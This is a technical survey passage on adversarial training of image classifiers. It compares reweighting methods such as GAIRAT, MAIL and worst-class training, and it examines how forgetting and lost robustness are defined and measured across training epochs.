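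Newer methods have not closed the gap for small networks. Wang and colleagues report in *Robust Alignment* that a strong earlier method reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Even the leading CIFAR-10 model is not robust on more than a quarter of the test images.

### More weight on samples near the boundary

If a network cannot make every sample robust, equal weights may waste effort on samples that are already safe. This is the argument for GAIRAT, the method that *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced. As training progresses, a growing majority of samples withstand the attack, and their combined effect on the updates can outweigh that of the few still close to the boundary. GAIRAT therefore multiplies each sample's loss by a weight:

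w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

K is the number of PGD steps, λ is a setting, and κ is the number of those steps at which the network still classifies the sample correctly. With K = 10 and λ = 0, a sample misclassified from the start has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 for κ = 3, 0.50 for κ = 5 and 0.02 for κ = 7. A sample still classified correctly at all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005. The method then rescales the weights within each batch, and it uses equal weights early in training, when the decision boundary is still poorly placed.

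These weights put more emphasis on fixing vulnerable samples than on keeping robust samples robust. A sample that withstands the whole attack has almost no influence on the updates, so little prevents them from moving the decision boundary towards it. Its weight rises again only after the attack has begun to succeed in fewer steps.

On CIFAR-10 with a large network, GAIRAT raised the best robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Most of this gain disappeared under a different attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the network's raw class scores by ten inside the attack, which restores gradients that had become too small to follow. GAIRAT's accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under this scaled attack. Standard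 adversarial training had 46.73% accuracy under ordinary PGD-20 and 52.61% under the scaled attack, which was weaker against it. Under the more damaging attack for each network, GAIRAT was less robust than standard adversarial training.

A count of attack steps is also a crude measure of distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give the example of an image that withstood 50 steps of PGD but fell to an improved version of the attack at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated it as safe. Their own method, MAIL, uses the network's probabilities on the attacked image. It subtracts the highest probability of any wrong class from that of the correct class, and calls the difference m. The weight, before rescaling, is

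w = 1 / ( 1 + e^(γ(m − β)) )

with γ and β as settings. Their tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-100 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with the standard loss | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

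With the standard loss, weighting by margin added six points under PGD but none under AutoAttack. Only the combination with TRADES improved on its baseline under both attacks. Its gain under AutoAttack was 2.5 points on this network and 0.5 points on a larger one.

The settings may explain part of the difference. For the standard loss, γ = 10 and β = −0.5, so a sample on the decision boundary (m = 0) has a weight of only 0.007, and nearly all the weight goes to samples that are misclassified under attack. For TRADES, γ = 2 and β = 0, and weights range only from 0.88 down to 0.12, so robust samples keep some influence. TRADES also has a clean loss that MAIL leaves unweighted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of milder weights.

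*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that the robust accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tends to fall as the attack scales up the class scores. The paper suggests that earlier methods aimed at robustness against PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new.

Researchers disagree on which samples deserve more weight. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues ranked training images by a running average of the probability that the network gave to the correct label under attack. They then varied the TRADES penalty separately on the hardest 30% and the easiest 30%. Increasing the penalty on the easy images gained more robustness and lost less clean accuracy than increasing it on the hard ones. Many of the hard images were difficult even for people to recognise. Ge and colleagues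 therefore recommend more robustness training on images that the network already classifies well under attack and less on the others, which is the reverse of GAIRAT.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, also argue against giving hard samples extra weight. They measured how consistently a network represents an image and its altered version. By this measure, the network had already learned the adversarial examples that still fool it better than the ones that don't. They think too much learning on hard samples damages the decision boundary. Neither paper tested forgetting directly, but the weights that Ge and colleagues propose would at least keep currently robust samples in the training updates.

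### The worst class instead of the average

An average over samples can also hide large differences between classes. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, measured robust accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class after standard adversarial training. The average was 51.4%, but individual classes ranged from 23.5% to 74%. They compare this to a road-sign classifier that is 99% accurate overall but never recognises a stop sign.

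Their method adds a maximum over classes:

min_θ max_c (1/n_c) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, c) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

where the sum covers the n_c training images of class c. Computing every class's loss before each update would take a full pass through the data, so the method estimates which classes are doing badly as it goes. It keeps a probability for each class, draws a class, picks one of its images at random and attacks it. A high loss raises that class's probability in later draws. Half of the draws ignore these probabilities and choose all classes equally often, so no class drops out of training. The extra computation is negligible.

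Pethick and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 under PGD-20, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, another dataset with ten classes:

| Dataset | Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-focused | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-focused | 25.2% | 4.0% |
| STL10 | Standard | 36.9% | 5.9% |
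| STL10 | Class-focused | 37.6% | 12.3% |

Unlike the gains from GAIRAT, this gain holds up under AutoAttack, where accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class rose from 12.6% to 20.7%. The trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy can also be adjusted. When 90% of the draws treated all classes equally, average accuracy was 51.1% and worst-class accuracy was about 27%. *WAT* (2023) has the same aim, uses a related method, and proves a guarantee on the worst-class loss.

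One could go further and take the maximum over individual samples. Pethick and colleagues included such a method in their comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it left the worst class at 23.7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method targets the worst samples regardless of class. But the method is also harder to use in practice, because it has to learn 50,000 weights instead of ten, and each sample comes up only about once per epoch. The class-focused method avoids this problem by averaging within each class, but this means one cat image can still lose its robustness while the other cats improve.

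### Should the attacker maximise the loss?

Another objection concerns the inner maximisation itself. In 2023, Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, Cevher and two other colleagues made the argument that Cevher's lecture presents. Lowering cross-entropy forces errors down, but an attacker can raise it without causing any. They conclude that the attacker and defender need different objectives, whereas the usual formula is a zero-sum game in which the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers.

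The mismatch grows with the number of classes. When the correct label is only slightly more probable than each of the others, the loss can be about 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with 100. A misclassified point that gives a wrong label probability 0.51 and the correct one 0.49 has a loss of only 0.71, however many classes there are.

Robey and colleagues prove that Cevher's alternative, which searches for the perturbation that gives a wrong class its largest lead over the correct one, avoids this problem. If the largest lead in the ball is positive, the perturbation causes an error; otherwise, the ball contains no adversarial example. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen point. When used to test nine leading CIFAR-10 models, the resulting attack, BETA, came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack with 30 steps and a single start.

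The benefit was much less clear for training. The table shows the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ResNet-18 trained with ten attack steps, at the best and last epochs. APGD is the PGD variant with automatic step sizes.

| Training | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

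At the best epoch, BETA and PGD training are practically equally robust. BETA's accuracy hardly declines afterwards, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. But the size of BETA's advantage is uncertain. At the last epoch it is 5.6 points under PGD-40 but only 1.5 under APGD, and APGD, normally the stronger attack, unexpectedly found fewer errors than PGD-40 in the PGD-trained network. Stopping PGD training at its best epoch also gives the same robustness as BETA with far less computation.

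The standard form also has a better theoretical defence than Robey and colleagues suggest when they say it voids all guarantees on robustness. As in the ideal case above, bringing the highest cross-entropy in the ball below ln 2 rules out every error there. BETA's objective gives a tighter bound because it ignores high-loss points that are still classified correctly, which matters most while losses are high. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of either objective.

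BETA changes which perturbation the network trains on, but it still averages over samples and uses only the current parameters. The network could therefore classify different images correctly at different epochs while its accuracy stays at about 44%.

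## What counts as a forgotten sample

Papers on adversarial training use "forgetting" and "oscillation" for at least four different results. Each needs its own test, and a network can show one without the others.

| Result | Test |
|---|---|
| Forgotten saved example | Save an adversarial example that the network classifies correctly, and run a later version of the network on it unchanged |
| Lost sample | Attack the original image afresh at an earlier and a later epoch |
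| Swing in robust accuracy | Compare total robust accuracy from epoch to epoch |
| Lost robustness to a kind of attack | Measure accuracy under an old attack before and after training on a new one |

### Saved adversarial examples

In *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, Wang and Ding (2025) attacked a network during training, kept the altered images that it still classified correctly, and ran the finished network on the same images. Accuracy on such a set starts at 100%, so every later error counts as forgetting. One of their examples is an altered CIFAR-10 picture of a ship. The network classified it correctly in the first three of five equal stages of training, and in stage 2 it gave "ship" a probability of 41.79%. In stages 4 and 5 it misclassified the picture, and the probability fell to 7.15%.

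The test must keep only correctly classified images. Wang and Ding contrast it with an experiment that Gupta, Dube and Verma published in 2020, which ran the final network on adversarial examples from different stages of training. An error in that kind of test is not necessarily forgetting, because the network may never have classified the example correctly.

A sample can lose its robustness within a single epoch. *MemLoss* (2025) describes a toy problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, in which PGD training ran for 120 epochs. At epoch 116, the decision boundary fitted that epoch's adversarial examples but no longer fitted those from epoch 115.

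### Lost samples

To find lost samples, one attacks each image twice, once against the earlier network and once against the later one. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, give an exact definition. They wrote it for replacing one model with another, but it works equally well for two epochs of one training run:

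RNF = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[ f_old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and f_new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]

Here m is the number of samples, x′ⱼ is the altered image that the attack finds against the old network, and x″ⱼ is the one it finds against the new network. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. RNF stands for "robustness negative flips".

A successful attack proves that the new network is not robust on a sample, but a failed attack on the old network does not prove that the old network was robust on it.

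### Why saved examples miss some losses

A saved adversarial example lies in the perturbation ball of its original image, so if the later network misclassifies the example, the image is not robust now. The image may have lost its robustness even if the network classifies the example correctly, because the network may misclassify another point in the ball.

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows both cases. With weights (2, −1) and a budget of 0.1, it was robust on the input (0.3, 0.2), labelled +1, because even the worst input in the ball, (0.2, 0.3), had a positive score of 0.1. Suppose one saves (0.2, 0.3) and training then changes the weights in one of two ways:

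| New weights | Score on the original input | Score on the saved example | Worst score in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.5) | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The sample is lost in both cases, but checking the saved example detects this only in the top row. With weights (−1, 2), the saved example's score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, while the new worst point is (0.4, 0.1), at the opposite corner of the ball. The saved example tests the direction in which the old network was weakest, but the new network can be weak in another, so checking only saved examples undercounts lost samples.

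This holds only if the saved examples come from attacks that failed. Suppose perturbation A fools the network at epoch 20. The next update corrects that error, but perturbation B in the same ball still fools the network. If A fools the network again at epoch 40, the network has forgotten a saved example, but the sample was never robust in between, so it does not count as lost.

A fresh PGD attack can also miss an error that a saved adversarial example exposes, so the best test uses both and counts a sample as non-robust if either causes an error.

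### Random crops and flips

The argument above assumes that the original image stays the same, but most training programs alter images at random before attacking them. A common method for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a random 32-by-32 window, and mirrors the result half the time. This gives 81 windows and, with mirroring, 162 versions of each image. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change many colour values by far more than 8/255, so different versions usually have separate perturbation balls.

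A perturbation from epoch 20 belongs to the cropped and flipped version of the photograph used in that epoch. If a later network misclassifies the saved image, it is not robust on that version, but it may still be robust on the unshifted photograph. Comparing the training records of two epochs has a similar problem, because a sample may seem forgotten only because the later crop was harder, even if the network treats both versions as it did before. The simplest remedy is to attack the unaltered photographs at both epochs. Another is to store the crop and flip with each saved example and run the new attack on that same version.

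### Gains and losses behind the total

Total robust accuracy shows only the difference between gains and losses. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 samples are robust at one epoch and 520 at the next:

| | Robust at the later epoch | Not robust at the later epoch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust at the earlier epoch | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Not robust at the earlier epoch | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

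Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 52%, but the network has lost 60 of the 500 samples that were robust before, a forgetting rate of 12%. Angioni and colleagues divide by all 1,000 samples, which would give 6%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Given only the two accuracies, the number of lost samples could be anything from 0 to 480.

A steady curve therefore doesn't show that individual samples are stable. Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.41 percentage points over the last five epochs, or about 41 test images, but many more images could have changed status because gains and losses cancel out. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the standard deviation was 8.87 points. Swings that large mean that many images changed status, but they don't identify which ones.

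Records for individual samples give more information, but they have to preserve the order of events. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) measures "learning stability", the share of epochs at which a network classifies a sample correctly under attack. Suppose one sample fails for 50 epochs and then withstands every attack for 50 more, while another fails and succeeds in alternate epochs. Both have a learning stability of 0.5, but the first never loses its robustness and the second loses it 49 times. Tests also have to be frequent enough, because testing every tenth epoch would miss that a sample became vulnerable at epoch 12 and robust again at epoch 18.

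### Robustness to an earlier kind of attack

A network can also lose robustness because its training switches to a different attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) consider a defender who has already deployed a robust classifier when someone publishes a new attack, for example one that distorts an image's geometry instead of its colour values. To test forgetting directly, they train a network for 100 epochs against the original attack, then for 10 epochs against only the new one, and measure accuracy under the original attack again. They also report "union accuracy", which counts a sample only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack known so far.

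Zhou and Hua (2024) describe the same problem in *Defense without Forgetting*, calling it catastrophic forgetting of attacks that the network had previously withstood. It also appeared in a preliminary experiment in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), where training against one attack after another lowered the sum of the robust accuracies, so the gains on new attacks were smaller than the losses on old ones.

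The guarantee that perfect training would rule out forgetting assumes a fixed perturbation ball. It fails if training moves from an L∞ budget of 8/255 to an L2 budget of 0.5, both of which Dai and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, which is outside the new ball. An L2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Even perfect training against one of these attackers would therefore leave some of the other's perturbations uncovered. Perfect training would still prevent forgetting if the L∞ budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Any loss of robustness at 8/255 would then reflect imperfect training.

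### False gains and losses

An attack that sometimes misses errors can make samples falsely appear to gain or lose robustness. Suppose that, of the 420 samples in the example that are not robust at either epoch, 100 are hard to attack, and a PGD run with a random start finds an error on each with probability 0.8. The chance that the attack misses the error at the earlier epoch and finds one at the later epoch is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for each of these samples. This produces an average of 16 false losses and, by the same calculation, 16 false gains. If the attack makes no other mistakes, the measured totals of robust samples are 520 and 540, with 76 losses and 96 gains. The rise of 20 is correct, but about a fifth of the measured losses are false.

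A simple control is to attack the same stored network twice with different random starts. The parameters are the same both times, so every disagreement between the runs comes from the attack rather than from forgetting. In the example, the tester would see about 16 losses in the control, and subtracting them from 76 leaves the true 60. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, adds further noise unless the tester disables it.

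More random starts also reduce the noise, though it may already be small. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network with PGD from one random start and from ten. Robust accuracy was 43.46% with one start and 43.43% with ten, and 30.28% and 30.18% at a larger perturbation budget. For these networks, the choice of starting point can explain very few apparent losses of robustness.

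Repeating an attack doesn't help if it misses the same errors every time, as PGD does on networks trained with GAIRAT. Dong, Liu and Shang found that going from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps lowered the accuracy of one such network only from 59.51% to 59.33%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 32.34%. Two PGD runs on this network could give almost identical results and both miss adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the samples. Under PGD, samples will falsely appear to gain robustness if gradients become harder to follow during training, and to lose it if gradients become easier to follow.

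Detecting such errors requires running a different kind of attack at both epochs with the same budget. AutoAttack is the usual choice, and running it on a random subset of the samples saves compute. Testing saved perturbations on earlier networks as well as later ones takes even less. If a perturbation found at epoch 60 fools the stored network from epoch 40, the sample was not robust at epoch 40, even if PGD found no successful perturbation then.

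### Forgetting events in ordinary training

Networks also forget individual images without any attack. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as one in which the network classifies a training image correctly at one update and incorrectly at the next. An image is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterwards.

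Toneva and colleagues checked an image only when it came up in a training batch, because checking every image after every update would take too much computation. Their counts of forgetting are therefore lower bounds. They trained five networks on each dataset, including permuted MNIST, which contains the MNIST digits with their pixels rearranged in one fixed way. They counted the images that were unforgettable in all five runs, then removed the least-forgotten images and trained again.

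| Dataset | Unforgettable images | Share removable without loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

Removing CIFAR-10 images at random instead lowered accuracy quickly. The most-forgotten images tended to look unusual or have wrong labels. The number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 89.2% between runs. As a control, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the gradients, producing random updates of a similar size. Images then had at most two forgetting events, so chance alone does not explain repeated forgetting.

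They also split 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random into two halves and trained a network on each in turn for 20 epochs. The network partly forgot the half it was not training on, even though both halves contained the same kinds of images. Forgetting therefore does not require a new task or a change in the data distribution.

A sample can be lost without a forgetting event, because a loss depends on the network's predictions across the whole ball around an image, while a forgetting event depends only on its prediction for the image itself. This happened in the linear example, where the original input kept a positive score after both changes of weights. Angioni and colleagues found that samples rarely lost both robustness and correct clean classification in the same model update.

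In ordinary training, a network can do without the easy images. Dong, Liu and Shang instead removed the hard CIFAR-10 images, those with the lowest learning stability, before adversarial training. They could discard up to 40% of the training set while losing less than one percentage point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A high count of forgetting events therefore does not prove that a sample matters for robustness.

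### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises, began on CIFAR-10 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. Between the best epoch and the end of training, accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robustness declined.

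The lost samples behind this fall are test images, which the network never trained on. Far fewer training samples may be lost. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost 100% of the training images correctly under PGD-10. At that point, hardly any training samples can count as lost under this attack, however much robustness the network has lost on test images. A study of forgetting therefore has to state which set of images it tested.

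Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse of robustness during training with a one-step attack such as FGSM. Wong and colleagues define it as accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% on the training data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, FGSM training from the unaltered image gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. With a random start, accuracy under PGD was 44.01%, and a step size of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step size of 16/255, it fell back to 0.00%.

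Almost every robust sample becomes a lost sample in such a collapse, but a test with FGSM would show the opposite. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes accuracy under FGSM rising rapidly while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Running PGD on a small batch of training images exposes the collapse, and Wong and colleagues used this check to stop training in time. A smaller step size can prevent the collapse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM with a reduced step and no random start reached the same robustness at 8/255 as FGSM with a random start.

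Rice and colleagues separate the two kinds of overfitting by how they are detected. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected on training data, using a stronger attack than the one used in training. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on test data. Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. With a step size of 7/255, their FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust test accuracy still fell from 46.3% at its best to 40.2% at the end.

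## Tests with adversarial examples saved from earlier epochs

The most direct evidence of forgetting comes from saving adversarial examples that a network classifies correctly during training, then testing the finished network on them. Wang and Ding ran this test on four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the finished network misclassified about one in ten of the saved images. Two older experiments seem to contradict this. In one, early adversarial examples caused few errors in the finished network. In the other, perturbations made for the network at one epoch worked almost as well on the network at the next epoch.

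### Five stages and a retest

Wang and Ding divided training into five equal stages and saved a set of correctly classified adversarial examples from each. After training, they tested the final network on all five sets. Their default network was PreActResNet-18, a small standard image classifier. They trained it with ten-step attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 128/255 (about 0.5) in the L2 norm.

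The table shows the final network's accuracy in percent on the examples from each stage:

| Dataset | Norm | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 88.36 | 91.43 | 89.21 | 90.65 | 90.21 | 89.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 89.34 | 90.67 | 90.56 | 91.84 | 90.63 | 90.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 77.74 | 87.87 | 88.33 | 89.25 | 89.35 | 86.51 |
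| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 78.89 | 89.34 | 88.21 | 88.50 | 90.17 | 87.02 |
| SVHN | L∞ | 88.61 | 92.52 | 92.45 | 92.91 | 90.18 | 91.33 |
| SVHN | L2 | 86.72 | 92.66 | 90.57 | 90.47 | 91.81 | 90.45 |
| TinyImageNet | L∞ | 58.98 | 81.53 | 80.70 | 81.05 | 75.83 | 75.62 |
| TinyImageNet | L2 | 65.18 | 81.85 | 79.70 | 82.37 | 82.73 | 78.37 |

The altered ship picture described earlier is one of the forgotten examples. In stage 2, the network classified it correctly but without much confidence, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.87. By stage 5, the loss had risen to 2.64.

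Wang and Ding also report a forgetting score, which they take from research on learning tasks in sequence:

FF = (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ ( maxₖ aₖⱼ − a_Tⱼ )

Here T is the number of stages, aₖⱼ is the accuracy on the examples of stage j after stage k, and the sum leaves out the last stage. Every set starts at 100%, so the score should equal 100 minus the average of the first four stages. For CIFAR-10 under L∞ that is 10.09, but the printed score is 10.03, which is 100 minus the average of all five. Seven of the eight printed scores use the average of all five. The eighth, 22.63 for TinyImageNet under L2, fits neither calculation and may be a misprint for 21.63. These differences don't change the overall result, since the largest is on CIFAR-100 under L2, where the stated formula gives 13.77 instead of 12.98.

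### Turnover or erosion

On CIFAR-10, the final network's accuracy on saved adversarial examples hardly depended on their age. Under L∞, it correctly classified 90.21% of the examples from the last stage of training and 88.36% of those from the first. If the network had gradually lost its early learning, accuracy would have been lowest on the oldest examples. Losing another 5% of the remaining examples with each additional stage, for instance, would have left the first-stage figure at about 73%. Most of the loss already appears in examples from the last fifth of training, so age explains little of it.

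Accuracy is lowest on the first-stage examples in all eight rows, and the gap is wide on the datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100 under L∞, it is 11.6 percentage points lower for the first stage than for the last. But stage 2 is within 1.5 points of the last stage, so the drop is limited to the earliest examples rather than growing steadily with age. On TinyImageNet under L∞, accuracy was lower on the newest examples than on those from the three middle stages. The first-stage results are probably poor because the parameters change fastest at the start and a network with 100 or 200 classes to separate takes longer to settle.

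A constant loss of about 10% can occur even if the network is not becoming less robust overall. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random seeds and compared them at their most robust epochs. With standard adversarial training, all ten networks were right on 25,927 of the 50,000 training images (about 52%) and wrong on 8,360 (about 17%). The results differed between networks for the other 15,713 (about 31%).

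Suppose that the same 31% also vary within a single training run, and that the network resists the attack on each of these images at a random half of the epochs. At any epoch the network is then robust on 52 + 15.5 = 67.5% of the images. At a second epoch it is still robust on 52 + 7.75 = 59.75% of them. Its accuracy at the second epoch on a set saved at the first would therefore be 59.75/67.5, or about 89%. This is close to what Wang and Ding measured on CIFAR-10, although total robust accuracy in the example never changes. The agreement is only suggestive, because Lee and Chung compared separate runs instead of epochs, and the random half is an assumption.

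The calculation also points to a selection effect. Wang and Ding chose examples that the network classified correctly at one moment, so accuracy on them will tend to be lower at any other moment, earlier or later. A useful control would run the stage 5 examples on a network saved at the end of stage 4. If accuracy there were also about 90%, the loss would mostly reflect images that keep switching between correct and incorrect classification. If it were much higher, the later training would have really reduced the network's robustness.

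The five sets also contain different images. Few images withstand attack early in training, and those that do are probably the easier ones, so similar scores for stages 1 and 5 do not show that any particular image is equally safe in both. An image can also enter a set once per epoch, so the percentages give more weight to images that are robust more often. In a 40-epoch stage, an image that is always robust can contribute 40 examples, while one that is robust half the time contributes about 20.

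### Training images or test images

Wang and Ding do not make clear whether the saved examples came from training or test images. They describe collecting the examples generated in each training epoch, which suggests training images, but they label the results "Robust Test Accuracy". "Test" could refer to retesting on the saved examples.

The losses are more surprising if the saved examples were made from training images, because the network kept training on new perturbations of those images until the end. If they were made from test images, robust overfitting would explain part of the result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, at least 14% of the test images that were robust at the best epoch were no longer robust at the end. A 10% loss on saved examples would therefore be unsurprising, especially since testing with saved examples misses some losses of robustness.

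Whether errors in the retest show forgetting also depends on which network Wang and Ding tested. For their main results, they use the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on validation data, which can come well before the last. They say they ran the retest after training was complete, which suggests they used the last epoch. If they used the best epoch instead, some stage 5 examples would come from later networks than the one they tested, and errors on those examples would not count as forgetting.

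Some errors may have little to do with attacks, because networks also forget images in ordinary training, as Toneva and colleagues showed. *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) describes the same effect in several networks and datasets. Many of the images that those networks misclassified at the end of training had been classified correctly for many epochs, so the earlier correct classifications were not luck. The forgetting also came in clusters, with many images classified correctly for the last time within the same few epochs.

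Running the final network on the unaltered version of each saved image would show how often adversarial training makes a network forget the image itself, and not just lose its resistance to a perturbation. The network has forgotten the image if it gets the unaltered version wrong too. This could be common on TinyImageNet, where even a much larger adversarially trained network in Wang and Ding's comparison classified only 51.56% of unaltered images correctly.

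### Training on one saved set at a time

Wang and Ding's second test produced much more forgetting. They first ran adversarial training as usual and saved all the adversarial examples from the last epoch of each stage, including those that fooled the network. Then they trained a new network to convergence on each saved set in order, without returning to earlier sets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24% by the end. Forgetting was also clear on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

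The successive sets contain altered versions of the same photographs with the same labels. They differ only in the perturbation, which is at most 8/255 per colour value, and possibly in the random crop and flip. The result shows that fitting one set of perturbations can give little protection against another set from the same perturbation balls.

Ordinary adversarial training differs from this test in ways that should reduce forgetting:

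- It makes new perturbations against the current network in every epoch. In the second test the perturbations were fixed, so the network could learn their particular patterns, as the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did.
- It passes over each set of perturbations only once, whereas the second test repeated each set until the network had fitted it.
- The network changes by only one epoch between one set of perturbations and the next. In the second test, the sets were a whole stage apart.

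The retest at the end of normal training is therefore the better measure of how much forgetting occurs in practice. In that retest, the network still classified 88.36% of the first-stage examples correctly.

Wang and Ding argue more broadly that adversarial training resembles learning a sequence of tasks, because the adversarial examples change as the network changes. To illustrate this, they trained a network on MNIST and plotted adversarial test examples every 20 epochs with t-SNE, a method for displaying high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The plots change visibly between epochs 20 and 180, but they do not show how far the examples moved, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours and can distort larger distances. In a sequence of real tasks the images or labels would change too, whereas here every adversarial example stays within 8/255 of an image that the network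 sees in every epoch.

### Early adversarial examples are weak

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, wanted to know whether the early epochs of adversarial training are worth the computation they require. They trained a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs with PGD-10. They then attacked the test images using the network's parameters from each earlier epoch, and tested the final network on the resulting adversarial examples. Unlike Wang and Ding, they kept all the examples, including those that had not fooled the earlier network.

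The final network had a clean accuracy of 86.8% and a robust accuracy of 48.5% under a direct attack. Its accuracy on adversarial examples saved from the early epochs was close to its clean accuracy. Examples saved after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, lowered its accuracy much more, because the parameters changed little from then on. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50.

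They concluded that the early attacks were largely wasted, and tested this by training on unaltered images until the loss levelled off and only then switching to adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, with early stopping in both cases:

| Network | Adversarial examples throughout | Unaltered images first |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 49.2% | 53.6% |
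| ResNet-50 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.6% | 41.1% |

Skipping the early attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points and cut the training time of the largest network from 10.9 to 4.1 hours, but switching after the learning rate had dropped did hurt accuracy. The comparison used PGD, not AutoAttack, so the exact gains are uncertain, but it gives no sign that final robustness depends on early adversarial examples. The examples forgotten most often in Wang and Ding's first-stage results therefore come from a phase of training that the network may hardly need, and later examples could matter more.

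Near-clean accuracy on early examples does not rule out forgetting. Suppose an early network withstands 400 of 1,000 attacks, and someone later runs the final network on all 1,000 altered images:

| | Final network correct | Final network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early network correct | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Early network wrong | 490 | 110 | 600 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Gupta and colleagues would measure the bottom row and get 85% accuracy, close to their network's clean accuracy. Wang and Ding would measure only the top row and find that the network had forgotten 10% of the examples in it. The final network is far better on these images overall, because it gained 490 and lost 40. The early attacks look weak because they exploited mistakes that the final network no longer makes.

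### Perturbations that carry over to the next epoch

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared networks a few epochs apart. They stored a network from each of the three epochs before a target epoch, attacked each one, and tested the target network on the resulting adversarial examples. They report the ratio between the two networks' error counts, and the equivalent ratio for the loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the ratios for neighbouring epochs were above 0.93. Networks trained in the same way from different random seeds gave lower ratios.

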